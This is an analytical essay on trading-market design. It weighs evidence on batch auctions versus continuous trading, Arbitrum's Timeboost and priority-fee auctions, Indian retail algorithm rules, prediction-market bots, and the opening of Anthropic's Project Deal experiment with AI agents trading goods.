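Indriawan and colleagues' estimate of trading costs is less reliable than their result on adverse selection. The effective spread is the sum of adverse selection and what the quote's owner keeps for other expenses and profit. Relative to Korea, adverse selection rose by about 1.7 basis points, while the owner's portion fell by about 1.9. Together these changes imply a slightly narrower spread, but the separate estimate for the whole spread shows it widening. The parts need not add up exactly, because each measure is rescaled before its change is estimated.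 Still, the discrepancy is as large as the effect, so the 5.1% estimate deserves some caution.

Citadel Securities' strongest evidence is on depth, the number of shares on offer. The average number within the five best price levels rose from about 600,000 to 1.3 million, and nothing similar happened in Hong Kong. Indriawan and colleagues found a small fall in depth, but they counted only shares at the best prices, so the two findings may be consistent. A large investor who has to trade through several price levels may have gained from the switch even if someone who bought a few hundred shares did not.

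Neither study can completely separate the effect of the switch from that of other events. Taiwan introduced new order types on the same day, having previously required every order to name a price limit. Citadel Securities' study covers a full year of pandemic trading, which gave other influences more time to affect its results, and Hong Kong may not have experienced those influences in the same way. The firm also has a commercial interest in the answer because it is a market maker, as The Trade noted in reporting on the study, and batch auctions would reduce what fast market makers can earn from their speed.

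On balance, the Taiwanese evidence supports the claim that continuous trading exposes quotes to more sniping. It is less clear whether investors paid more as a result, partly because the results differed between shares. Indriawan and colleagues found higher costs in the most heavily traded third of their sample but no net change in the least traded third, where other costs fell enough to offset the rise in adverse selection.

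### Who gained from the switch

*Frequent Batch Auctions vs. Continuous Trading* (Lee, Riccò and Wang, 2026) offers some evidence of which traders gained and which lost, which average trading costs do not show. According to Aldridge's account of the paper, continuous trading improved liquidity and made prices more accurate for small and medium-sized companies, with little effect on their accuracy for large ones. Faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies' shares lost more.

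If this is right, the market for smaller shares improved on average, but the people least able to compete on speed did worse. A regulator who looked only at spreads would count the switch as a success in that market. Aldridge doesn't report how large the individuals' losses were, so it is hard to say whether they were serious.

Tseng's evidence from the earlier cuts is more mixed. When the interval fell from ten seconds to five, institutions' share of trading rose by about 1.6%, and individuals' orders in large companies became less likely to trade in the auction they were sent for. But individuals' combined risk of trading at outdated prices or not trading at all fell. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the reductions from 25 seconds to 5 improved the market overall.

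These findings are compatible with the case for batch auctions, because a 25-second interval can be too long even if batch auctions with a shorter interval would improve on continuous trading. Taiwan never tried an interval of a tenth of a second. It switched from fairly slow auctions to continuous trading, so the fast auctions that Budish and colleagues want remain largely untested.

### The cost of waiting

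The main economic objection to batch auctions is that they delay prices. In a continuous market, traders can act on news immediately, and everyone learns from the resulting price. In a batch market, no new price can appear until the next auction, and a trader who decides to trade at a random moment waits, on average, half the time between auctions.

Aldridge bases the objection partly on a model by Du and Zhu (2017), in *What is the Optimal Trading Frequency in Financial Markets?*, of how often a market should hold auctions so that shares end up with the people who value them most. If news comes on a schedule, the market should hold an auction each time news arrives. But most news is unpredictable, and auctions should then be far more frequent than news, because otherwise traders are stuck with holdings they no longer want. Tseng also takes from the model the result that fast traders prefer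 frequent auctions and slow traders prefer less frequent ones, so choosing an interval is partly choosing which traders to favor.

How serious the objection is depends on the time between auctions. With an auction every tenth of a second, orders would wait a twentieth of a second on average, and there would be 600 auctions a minute. London had about one race a minute in a large company's shares. The comparison is rough because races are not the only sign of news, but it suggests that auctions could easily be far more frequent than most news. Jagannathan (2022), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, fed the orders from a continuous market into auctions one second apart and got nearly the same trades and prices. Real traders would change their orders under a new rule, so this is evidence only about the effect of the delay.

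The objection has more force against five-second auctions. Lee and colleagues found that prices in smaller shares became more accurate after the switch, as the objection would lead us to expect. The evidence is weaker for the largest 100 companies. Indriawan and colleagues found that only one of their four measures of price accuracy improved, while the others barely changed. Perhaps enough traders were watching these companies to keep quotes up to date even with five-second auctions.

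Batching may have other side effects. In a model by Ge and Yang (2025), in *Frequent batch auction versus continuous time auction*, it improves liquidity but makes prices more volatile, the reverse of the change in volatility that Indriawan and colleagues measured in Taiwan. Jagannathan found that one-minute auctions would make price crashes considerably less severe. But a one-minute auction makes investors wait half a minute on average, and the AI agent with an 18-second lead still kept 30% of its edge at that interval. Protecting people from agents that are several seconds faster would therefore require long waits in a market where prices change all day.

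### Auctions in Europe and a delay in America

Several European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. These auctions grew after the European Union limited "dark" trading, in which venues hide orders until they trade. In a 2019 review, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) found that traders had pegged 99.9% of the orders in these auctions to prices set elsewhere. About 80% of orders traded at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices on the continuous market.

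Aldridge takes this as a sign that batch auctions need continuous markets to supply their prices. But traders have little reason to work out a price when they can copy one from a continuous exchange. If the whole market used batch auctions, they would have no continuous price to copy and would have to set their own, as they did in Taiwan. The European figures show that auctions run alongside continuous trading do little to end the race, because the price still comes from the continuous market, where firms are racing.

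Batch auctions may help the people who use them. *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* links periodic auctions to lower adverse selection costs, although the auctions replaced only part of the liquidity lost to trading restrictions.

The American exchange IEX instead delayed all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. Unlike a batch auction, this delay preserves the sequence in which orders arrive. If a sniper's order arrives five microseconds before the owner's cancellation, it is still five microseconds ahead after the delay, and it still wins.

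A uniform delay does help if the exchange itself updates a trader's price. A trader can peg an order to the midpoint of prices on other exchanges, and IEX's computer can adjust it while the snipers' orders are still waiting. This protects traders who are willing to follow prices elsewhere, but not those who post a fixed price and have to cancel it themselves. A batch auction would protect both groups.

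### Why exchanges keep the race

Competition for investors may not lead exchanges to adopt batch auctions, even if the benefits are as large as supporters believe. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) explain why in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*. Exchanges sell speed, through colocation and the earliest possible access to their prices. Demand for these services depends on the advantage of being first, so an exchange that ended the race to trade first could hurt its own profits even if investors benefited.

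Trading fees create a similar incentive, because the exchange can charge for each successful snipe. Volume rose after Taiwan's switch even though Indriawan and colleagues estimated that trading costs had gone up. They suggest that additional latency arbitrage more than replaced any business lost from investors who traded less. In London, races account for about a fifth of trading volume in the largest companies. Some of those trades would take place under any rules, but few exchange managers would want to risk losing the rest.

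Exchanges that experiment with batch auctions tend to protect their existing business. In 2021 the American operator Cboe got permission to hold periodic auctions on BYX, one of its smaller exchanges, and planned to keep continuous trading alongside them. That limits the commercial risk but still lets fast firms compete on speed in the continuous market.

Taiwan still uses batch auctions for odd lots, which are trades of fewer than 1,000 shares and are popular with individual investors. According to Taiwan News, the exchange has proposed cutting the interval between these auctions from five seconds to one, starting in July 2027, if the regulator approves. The exchange's chairman, Sherman Lin, discussed a shorter interval with the Taipei Times (2026) as part of an effort to improve the odd-lot system. The exchange was also planning longer trading hours to attract more demand.

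Shortening the interval from five seconds to one would cut the average wait from 2.5 seconds to half a second, which most small investors would probably welcome. But a trader who reacts a tenth of a second sooner would have an advantage in 10% of intervals instead of 2%. That is still far below the advantage in a continuous market. If the odd-lot auctions still favour the earliest order at a given price, changing that rule might help slow investors more than keeping the five-second interval.

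Exchanges profit from speed, so regulators would probably have to impose any general move to batch auctions. Indriawan and colleagues advise caution, because the effect on total trading costs could vary across markets. An exchange could also auction a head start directly, as the blockchain network Arbitrum does, which would preserve its income from speed while discouraging spending on faster equipment.

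## Selling the fast lane: Arbitrum's Timeboost auction

Arbitrum, a network on which people trade digital currencies, began auctioning a head start to traders in April 2025. In September 2026, its members voted to replace the auction. The traders use ordinary bots rather than language models, but the case is useful because anyone could enter and the bids and trades are public.

A blockchain processes transactions one at a time, so their order affects who profits. Many trades go through automated pools, which hold two currencies and set the price between them by a formula. When the price of ether (Ethereum's currency) jumps on a large exchange such as Binance, a pool keeps selling at its old price until someone trades with it, so the first buyer gets a bargain. Whoever controls the order of transactions can take first place or sell it, and can also buy just before a customer's large purchase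 and sell just after it. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from reordering, inserting or leaving out transactions. As Aldridge points out, blockchains process trades in batches, much as Budish and colleagues recommend for shares, but a "block builder" chooses the order within each batch. This brings back the front-running that batch auctions are meant to remove.

On Arbitrum, a single computer called the sequencer sets the order of transactions. It keeps them private until they are ordered, so nobody can trade ahead of a customer, but traders still race to trade at an outdated pool price. Anyone with a bot who can pay the network's fees can join the race.

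### Copies as lottery tickets

Until April 2025, Arbitrum's sequencer processed transactions in order of arrival. In *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, Capponi and Zhu (2025) explain that random delays on the public networks leading to the sequencer kept traders from competing mainly on equipment, the way they do in London. Traders instead sent many copies of the same transaction, hoping that one would arrive first. The other copies failed but still incurred a fee.

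If the delays follow an exponential distribution, a trader's chance of winning equals their share of all the copies sent. This is a Tullock contest, so if copies become cheaper, traders just send more of them. Five equal traders competing for $10 would spend $8 between them and keep 40 cents each on average, whether they sent 800 copies at a cent each or 1,600 at half a cent. In this model the fees go to the network, so the waste is the capacity that failed copies use up.

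### What Arbitrum sold

Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum, designed Timeboost to replace this race with a payment. Each auction sold one minute's use of a fast lane. Traders submitted sealed bids, and the highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid, subject to a minimum of 0.001 ether, or a few dollars. During that minute, the sequencer handled the winner's transactions on arrival and held everyone else's for 200 milliseconds. This head start was at least 20,000 times the usual winning margin in London. If nobody bought the minute, there was no delay.

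Nearly all the revenue went to the treasury of the Arbitrum DAO, the organisation through which holders of Arbitrum's token govern the network.

Capponi and Zhu's model predicts that traders without the fast lane will send fewer copies, because they are unlikely to win. Identical traders bid until the winner, after paying, is no better off than the losers, and all end up with less than they had before the auction. As the head start gets longer, the treasury's share approaches the whole prize and the traders' net gains approach zero. Equal players in an all-pay auction also end up with nothing, but they use up the prize in effort instead of paying it to a treasury. So even in theory, the auction shares the winnings with the network's owners rather than with the losing traders.

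Capponi and Zhu tested the model by comparing Arbitrum with similar networks before and after the change. Duplicate transactions fell and the network's revenue rose, while traders outside the fast lane failed more often when they competed for an opportunity.

Messias and Torres (2025) are more critical of Timeboost in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*. In an updated version of their study, covering January 2025 to April 2026, they found that 30% of the 48.5 million fast-lane transactions failed. They conclude that Timeboost moved the spam into the fast lane instead of reducing it. But in their data, the share of transactions that failed across the whole network fell slightly, from 13.8% to 12.6%. Not every failure is a duplicate, either. A fast-lane trader cannot see the delayed transactions that the sequencer is about to process, and one of them may already have changed the price.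 The comparison with other networks is better evidence on duplicates because it accounts for changes that affected all of the networks.

### Three winners

The auction was open to anyone, but few traders took part. Messias and Torres counted 494,608 auctions in the first year and only 40 bidding addresses, with a median of two bids per auction. Three bidders won 99.74% of the auctions. Two were the trading firms Wintermute and Selini Capital, which together won 77%. The third, Kairos, resold access.

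Traders mainly used the fast lane for arbitrage between pools and large exchanges, which requires money in both places and a good estimate of price movements over the next minute. Winners used the lane in only about 11% of the blocks processed during their minute, so they paid for a lot of time they did not use. A small trader who wanted priority for one transaction had to outbid a firm that could profit from dozens.

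Traders who arbitraged only between pools could not have afforded the fast lane. According to Messias and Torres, such trades earned about 135 ether through the fast lane over the year, while its buyers paid about 2,400 ether in fees. These traders mostly stayed in the slow lane, which handled 89% of arbitrage between pools. Timeboost therefore concentrated one kind of opportunity but did not shut smaller traders out of the whole market.

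Estimates of the treasury's share of fast-lane arbitrage profits vary widely. The figures in Messias and Torres imply that about 43% went to auction fees over the year. *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 12.5% in early February 2026. It counts only profitable trades, which lowers the percentage, and covers a much shorter period. On either estimate, the traders kept more than half of the profit before their other expenses.

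One would expect this when bidders are unequal. Suppose a minute of fast-lane access is worth $50 to one firm, $40 to a second and $5 to everyone else. The first firm wins, pays $40 and keeps $10. If the second firm stops bidding, the price falls to $5 and the first keeps $45. The treasury's income therefore depends on a strong runner-up, and Timeboost had only two strong bidders.

### What resale did to the price

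Resale could have opened the lane to smaller traders. Kairos bought the lane a minute at a time, then ran its own auctions roughly every 100 milliseconds so that customers could pay for a single transaction. Resale did poorly at first. Messias and Torres found that Kairos paid 301 ether for the lane over the year and received only 12 ether in publicly visible payments, many of them for the smallest amount it accepted. More than 40% of the transactions in its minutes failed, partly because it sent several customers after the same opportunity.

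Kairos then offered a dedicated service for arbitrage between pools and exchanges, and customers paid for it privately. On 12 February 2026, Wintermute and Selini began using it and largely stopped bidding against each other. Öz and colleagues studied the period that followed.

| Period in 2026 | Minimum price (ether) | Auctions won by Kairos | Typical price paid, as a share of the winning bid |
|---|---|---|---|
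| 1–12 February | 0.001 | 1.4% | 63% |
| 12–18 February | 0.001 | 99.6% | 43% |
| 18–25 February | 0.0075 | 24% of the few held | Too few bids to say |
| 25 February – 12 March | 0.001 | 78% | 15% |

In the first week Kairos usually bid 0.004 ether and paid little more than the minimum. On 17 February an unidentified bidder spent about seven hours bidding 0.00397 ether, just below Kairos. That bidder won almost no auctions but roughly quadrupled the price Kairos paid, which shows how much one serious rival could raise the treasury's revenue.

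Arbitrum then raised the minimum bid to 0.0075 ether. Over the following week, only 194 of about 10,000 auctions received any bids, so Arbitrum restored the old minimum.

The fall from 63% to 15% overstates the treasury's loss, because Kairos also began to bid much more. Auction payments fell by about half, from 12.5% to 6.7% of fast-lane profits. The traders' estimated profits before those payments stayed about the same, so resale seems to have redistributed the gains without adding much to them. Outsiders can't tell how Kairos and the two firms divided the difference. Öz and colleagues call this coordination but stress that they saw no evidence of an explicit agreement.

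The Block's *Arbitrum transaction ordering system Timeboost generates $2 million in fees* reported that Timeboost had earned $2 million within three months of launch. By mid-April 2026 the treasury had collected about $7.1 million, but the advisory firm Entropy estimated that revenue had since fallen to about $2 million a year.

### The designers change course

Before these results, Offchain Labs' *Debunking Common Misconceptions About Timeboost* had answered the fear of monopoly by arguing that a dominant firm would have to keep outbidding everyone else for an advantage of only 200 milliseconds. That argument depends on rivals continuing to bid. Even if they do, a firm that makes more money from the lane than they can may be willing to outbid them every minute.

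Öz and colleagues suggest ways to fix the auction, including a minimum price that rises when markets are volatile and the lane is worth more. Applied to past bids, this minimum would have raised at least 80% of the sum of the winning bids. But this calculation assumes that bidders would have bid the same amounts, and in February they left when the minimum rose. One of the researchers, Mamageishvili, helped design Timeboost and works at Offchain Labs.

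Offchain Labs proposed a larger change in *Transition Arbitrum One ordering policy to Priority Gas Auctions* (2026). It blamed Timeboost's low participation on the need to build bidding software and forecast profits for a whole minute. A small trader replied that the main obstacle was capital, because Wintermute could trade with far more of it each minute and the trader could never expect to earn enough to outbid it. Cheap AI agents could help small traders with the software but would not give them more capital.

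Arbitrum's *Introduction to PGA (Priority Gas Auctions)* describes the replacement, which was due to start some time after the September vote. Users can attach a priority fee to each transaction, and the sequencer sorts transactions by fee every 125 milliseconds. Transactions move up the queue as they wait, so those without a priority fee still get through. The treasury receives 97% of the priority fees.

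Selling priority one transaction at a time should help traders with little capital, since they no longer have to buy a full minute of priority that they can't fully use. Speed will still matter at the end of each round. With 125-millisecond rounds, a 5-millisecond lead would matter about 4% of the time, by the same reasoning as for batch auctions. The operator may shorten the rounds to 25 milliseconds, which would raise the figure to 20%.

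The best evidence on this design comes from Base, another network. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili, 2026) studies Base's move in July 2025 from one auction every two seconds to ten shorter ones in the same interval. It compares 3,032 addresses belonging to arbitrage bots with other busy addresses, and finds that the change cut the bots' priority fees by 59%. In their model, shorter rounds leave less time for prices to move, so each opportunity is worth less. Speed beat a higher bid in at most 2.7% of contested opportunities by value.

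A network that shortens its rounds may therefore collect less per transaction. It is also unclear whether the winners on Base are more varied than those on Arbitrum, because the study measured fees rather than market shares, and thousands of addresses could belong to far fewer competitors. Wintermute alone used 115 addresses for its fast-lane arbitrage.

### CoW Swap: competing to serve the batch

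On CoW Swap, a trading service on Ethereum and other networks, users state what they want to exchange instead of racing or bidding for priority. The service collects their orders into batches. According to *An Analysis of Intent-Based Markets* (2024), specialised traders called solvers then compete in an auction to execute the orders at a uniform clearing price. A user gains nothing by placing an order a few milliseconds before someone else in the same batch.

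Solvers win by offering users a better deal, so their competition benefits the users whose orders create the opportunity, whereas Timeboost's bids went to the treasury. But *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes* (2025) cites research that found direct trades between users to be negligible. Solvers therefore usually have to find the other side of the trade in a pool, on an exchange or in their own holdings, which again favours firms with capital.

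Even so, the solver market is less concentrated than the Timeboost auction. In data up to February 2025, the largest solver, again Wintermute, handled 25% of CoW Swap's volume, and the next five handled about 10% each. On UniswapX, a competing service, two firms handled more than 90%.

The rules for paying solvers can shift these shares. Zhang (2026), in *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges*, examined a December 2025 reform that tied the maximum reward to the revenue an order brings in, which made large orders more attractive to win. About 21 solvers remained active, but the largest one's share of trading value rose from 30% to 40%. Most of the overall increase in concentration came from one firm, Rizzolver. Even without that firm, business became more concentrated in orders above $100,000 and less concentrated in orders below $10,000.

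Zhang detected no change in the average prices users received. The test could reliably detect only changes of about 7 basis points or more ($70 on a $100,000 trade), so users may have gained or lost smaller amounts.

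## Trading algorithms for retail investors: India and prediction markets

Anyone with a bot could bid in Arbitrum's auction, but most people don't have one. India has written rules that let ordinary investors use trading software through their brokers. Prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections, let anyone connect a bot. There are detailed records of who wins and loses in both markets, although the Indian records mostly predate the new rules.

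### Who loses in Indian derivatives

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, studies who makes money in equity derivatives, which are futures and options on shares and share indices. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell at a set price by a set date. Most Indian derivatives trading is in index options within a day of expiry. These options cost little, and small moves in the index change their prices sharply.

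According to SEBI (2024), 93% of individual traders lost money between April 2021 and March 2024, and their losses exceeded ₹1.8 trillion. The regulator's latest update, *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026), found that 87.7% lost money in the year to March 2026, down from 90.9% the year before. Total net losses fell 18% to ₹917 billion (roughly $10 billion) because fewer people traded. The average loss per trader rose slightly, to ₹117,000.

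Most of the money went to proprietary firms, which trade on their own account, and to foreign investors. The figures below are before transaction costs. Those for 2024 come from SEBI's earlier study, as reported in Outlook Business' *F&O Frenzy*.

| Year to March | Individuals (₹ billion) | Proprietary firms (₹ billion) | Foreign investors (₹ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | more than −610, including some others | +330 | +280 |
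| 2025 | −979 | +460 | +311 |
| 2026 | −722 | +445 | +139 |

Before costs, derivatives trading is close to zero-sum, because one trader's gain is another's loss. In the year to March 2026, all other groups together gained almost exactly what individuals lost. Individuals also paid about ₹250 billion in brokerage, taxes and other charges. Even if everyone traded equally well, the average trader would lose money after these costs.

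Insurance probably explains little of the losses. Some shareholders may have bought options that pay out if shares fall, but 35% of the people who traded derivatives over the two years owned no shares at the end.

Patankar and Rath attribute 99% of the profits of proprietary firms and foreign investors to "algo entities". The earlier study gave 96% for proprietary firms and 97% for foreign investors. An algo entity is anyone who placed at least one algorithmic order during the year, so these percentages show that the profitable firms use algorithms, but not how much of the profit the algorithms earned. Using algorithms also didn't ensure a large share of the profits. In the latest year, 323 proprietary firms used them, but the ten firms with the highest turnover took about three quarters of all proprietary profits.

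The data on individuals are harder to interpret. About 15% are counted as algorithm users, and this group accounted for about 30% of individuals' gross losses over two years. But the group includes people whose brokers automatically closed their positions near the end of the day. These people are day traders, who may lose more than others whether or not they use software.

### India's rules for retail algorithms

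SEBI's February 2025 circular, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*, lets investors either use a provider's algorithm through their broker or write their own.

Under the first route, the exchange must accept the provider and approve each algorithm, then approve it again if the provider changes it. Every order carries an identifier, so the exchange can trace a faulty algorithm and switch it off. A provider that hides an algorithm's logic from its users must also register as a research analyst and keep a research report on the algorithm. The provider legally acts as the broker's agent, and the broker must handle complaints and watch for prohibited activity. The National Stock Exchange's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) adds that these algorithms must run on the broker's servers. Algorithms also may not send market orders, which accept whatever price is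 available.

Investors who write their own algorithms face lighter rules. The broker Zerodha's guide, *A comprehensive overview of NSE's circular on the new retail algo trading* (2025), explains that they don't have to register an algorithm that places up to 10 orders per second in each market segment on each exchange. Their orders still carry a standard tag and must come from a fixed internet address. Above that rate, they must register the algorithm and may share it only with their spouse, dependent children and dependent parents.

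Anyone can exceed the threshold by registering, and it does not slow professional firms at all, so it does not work like the ceiling on effort in the all-pay auction. It also applies to the number of orders, not how quickly each one arrives. The rules should make retail algorithms safer and easier to trace, but they do little to close the gap between retail investors and the professional firms they trade against.

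SEBI first planned for its rules to take effect in August 2025. After brokers asked for more time, SEBI (2025) let those that were ready begin on 1 October and required all brokers to comply from 1 April 2026.

Some brokers may be classifying ordinary customers as "tech-savvy" investors, who write their own code, to avoid stricter rules. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported in November that the National Stock Exchange had warned brokers against this. Tech-savvy clients must waive the right to use the exchange's complaints procedure for losses caused by their algorithm's logic. A broker that fails to obtain this waiver can be fined ₹5,000 per client, up to ₹100,000. The fine reaches its maximum at 20 clients, so it is a weak deterrent for a large broker.

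SEBI has published no data on how retail investors have fared under the new rules. Its latest study ends on 31 March 2026, the day before the rules applied to every broker. Losses fell that year, but the fall can't be credited to the new rules because it followed earlier restrictions on weekly options and contract sizes. The study does not claim to show the effect of those restrictions either. A useful test would compare returns, after subscriptions and other costs, between people who use approved algorithms and similar people who trade by hand.

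### Who profits on prediction markets

A typical prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Traders bet against each other, not against a bookmaker. On Polymarket, the best-studied platform, a public blockchain records the trades of every account, or "wallet". *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that one person may use several wallets and several people may share one.

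*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) analysed 588 million Polymarket trades. Among users who made money, the top 1% took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders mostly posted quotes, while unsuccessful traders accepted other people's.

Bots on Polymarket made money as a group, but most individual bots lost money. Silverman, Popper and Patino, in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, examined about two million wallets active between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They labelled a wallet a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades on the days it was active or made at least 1,000 trades overall. Together, the bots gained $131 million, and everyone else lost the same amount. The gains went mainly to 823 accounts that made more than $100,000 each.

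The "bot" label is imprecise. The data firm Dune notes that some phone tools let people place a bet with one tap, which produces trading that looks just like automation, so some of the losing "bots" may be people using an app. It is also impossible to tell from trade counts whether a wallet belongs to a conventional program or to an AI agent that anyone could buy.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses anonymised account data provided by Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. In Kalshi's 2024 election markets, traders who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of volume and earned the highest returns, while people who traded once earned the lowest. But these markets ran for only a month before the election, and much of the money depended on one result. The busiest traders put 64% of their volume in the main contract on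 Trump, while the one-time traders put 73% on Harris. If Harris had won, the ranking of returns might have been very different.

### Speed, forecasts or capital

Fast bots can profit from arbitrage. If a contract that pays when an event happens costs 48 cents and the opposite contract costs 49 cents, a trader who buys both spends 97 cents and is sure to receive $1. The first bot to notice keeps the 3 cents. The trade carries some risk, because the second price can change after the bot has bought the first contract. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) estimated that this and related strategies earned about $39.6 million on Polymarket, including $2.0 million for the most successful account.

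Most of the bots' advantage seems to come from buying days earlier than casual traders rather than from fast equipment. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises a study of 222 million trades by the finance researcher Joshua Della Vedova. Casual traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while bots picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million. The bots typically bought more than eight days before the outcome was settled, and casual traders about three. This earlier timing accounted for roughly 70% of the bots' advantage, and most of the rest came from posting their own quotes instead of accepting other traders' quotes.

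Della Vedova concludes that profits come from execution, meaning the price a trader gets, and not from better forecasts. The evidence against better forecasts is weaker than it looks, because the share of winning bets is a poor measure of forecasting. Someone who buys only 85-cent contracts has to be right 85% of the time to break even. A trader who makes equal-sized bets and wins half of them profits only by paying less than 50 cents on average, and recognising such a bargain may take a better estimate of the odds than the seller had. Bots in the study don't pick more winners, but they could still be better at spotting wrong prices.

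Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, found that contracts costing less than 10 cents tended to be overpriced and those costing 80 to 90 cents underpriced. Buyers of the underpriced contracts gained an average of about 1 cent per contract before fees. Any agent could follow that pattern, but fees could wipe out the profit. Kalshi, for example, charges 7% × price × (1 − price) for accepting a quote, or about 0.9 cents on an 85-cent contract (*PredictionMarketBench*, 2026).

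Capital helps a trader post quotes, which requires leaving money on the exchange, often for days. Pat Akey told Silverman and colleagues that profitable traders generally have money to spare for this. Capital also makes fixed costs smaller relative to profit. A strategy that earns 2% a month makes $20 on $1,000 and $20,000 on $1 million, so a $50 monthly subscription to an AI agent would exceed the first trader's profit but take only 0.25% of the second's.

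However, having more money was not enough to make individual traders profitable. In India, 81% of those who declared incomes above ₹10 million lost money, compared with 88% of those below ₹500,000. The 20 individuals with the highest turnover lost a combined ₹770 million before costs.

The prediction-market evidence therefore points mainly to patient quoting, which takes both automation and capital. Speed also matters, because traders have to keep their quotes up to date. A cheap agent could give an ordinary trader the automation and perhaps some forecasting skill, but not the capital.

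### Why winning bots are poor evidence

No wallet study has isolated the AI agents sold to the public, so there is no good estimate of what their users earn. Better forecasts would not guarantee a profit. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, note that classical theory equates accuracy with profit only for one type of automated market maker, a formula that quotes prices to all traders. Polymarket and Kalshi match traders' orders with each other, so profit also depends on the orders other traders place and how quickly they cancel them.

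Fees make it even harder to profit. An agent that accepts a 50-cent quote on Kalshi pays a 1.75-cent fee, so it breaks even only if the true probability is at least 51.75%. Posting a quote cuts the fee to 0.44 cents, but the agent has to wait for someone to accept it, and the person most eager to accept may know something the agent doesn't.

Reports of successful bots also suffer from survivorship bias, because people advertise the winners and not the losers. Suppose 10,000 bots have no skill and each has an even chance of making money in any month. About ten of them will make money ten months in a row. Anyone who saw only those ten would think the bots were reliable.

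In real trading records, skill is hard to distinguish from this kind of luck. Akey and colleagues found that monthly performance on Polymarket persisted modestly, but they warn that this may reflect which traders stay in the sample rather than skill. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia, 2026) also reports that the past success of profitable wallets is difficult to turn into repeatable returns. Traders who copy a winner also buy later, usually after the price has moved.

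Prediction markets are also zero-sum before fees, so even if everyone got a skilled agent, casual traders could lose less only if someone else earned less.

### Fees and delays aimed at fast bots

In late 2025 Polymarket launched contracts on whether a cryptocurrency would rise or fall over the next 15 minutes. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* describes how bots watched prices on large cryptocurrency exchanges and bet at Polymarket's outdated odds before they adjusted.

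In January 2026 Polymarket began charging a fee on its 15-minute crypto markets to "takers", traders who accept an existing quote. Polymarket pays the money out each day to the "makers" who posted those quotes, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Users Approve Of New Fees On 15-Minute Crypto Markets*. Dune put the fees at $24 million in the first three months. By March, Polymarket had extended the fee to selected sports and most other subjects.

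Such a fee stops a bot whose head start is worth less than the fee, but not one that can gain 5 cents by paying 2 cents. Slow traders who want to place a bet now also pay the fee.

Qin and Yang estimate that the fees widened trading spreads by about 0.8 cents per $1 contract and slightly reduced wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to inflate volume. The spread estimate looks too large because, by the same measure, the typical spread across the platform rose only from 0.67 cents in 2025 to 0.78 cents in early 2026. Qin and Yang also warn that their method understates the uncertainty. The method leaves out the short-term currency markets, where the bots were most active.

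Trading in those markets became more one-sided after the fees began, which Qin and Yang interpret as casual traders leaving while better-informed ones stayed. If they are right, the fees had nearly the opposite effect from what Polymarket intended. But the one-sidedness of trading was already changing before the fees began, so the fees may not be the cause. The study does not show whether fast bots earned less.

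Polymarket has also used delays. It used to hold takers' orders for 500 milliseconds, but early in 2026 traders noticed that the delay on currency markets was gone, according to a post republished by the trading platform MEXC. *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* describes a later 250-millisecond delay, during which takers cannot cancel their orders.

Suppose the price of bitcoin jumps, a sniper's order arrives 20 milliseconds after the jump, and the quote's owner tries to cancel at 150 milliseconds. Without a delay, the sniper wins. With the new delay, the order takes effect only at 270 milliseconds, after the quote has been cancelled. IEX's delay also holds up cancellations, so the sniper would still have won.

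Makers, who are already the most successful traders on the platform, benefit most. Qin and Yang found that 1% of maker addresses supplied 84% of maker volume. Casual traders gain only if competition leads these makers to offer better prices in return for the protection.

Crypto.com's prediction market makes customers wait three seconds when they bet on a game but exempts market makers, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025). If a team scores during those three seconds, market makers can change their prices before the customer's bet goes through.

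## Anthropic's office marketplace: stronger and weaker agents trading real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports on a week-long experiment in December 2025 in which AI agents did all the buying and selling in a second-hand market for staff at the company's San Francisco office. Because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decided at random who got the better agent, it could separate the effect of a good agent from the effect of an owner's money and experience, which isn't possible with records from share and prediction markets.

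### The same people in four markets

Sixty-nine employees took part. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for the agent. It also gave each person a $100 budget, which it paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. After the interviews, the agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's Slack by themselves, and nobody could intervene.

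The software picked agents at random to post, bid or agree to a sale, so nobody could gain by replying faster. Everyone also had one agent and the same budget. The remaining possible advantage was the quality of the agent, which is hard to isolate in financial markets.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In two, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, with equal odds. Participants didn't know about this difference. They learned which copy's deals would count only after completing a survey about the results of all four. It was one of the all-Opus markets, and they then met to exchange the goods.

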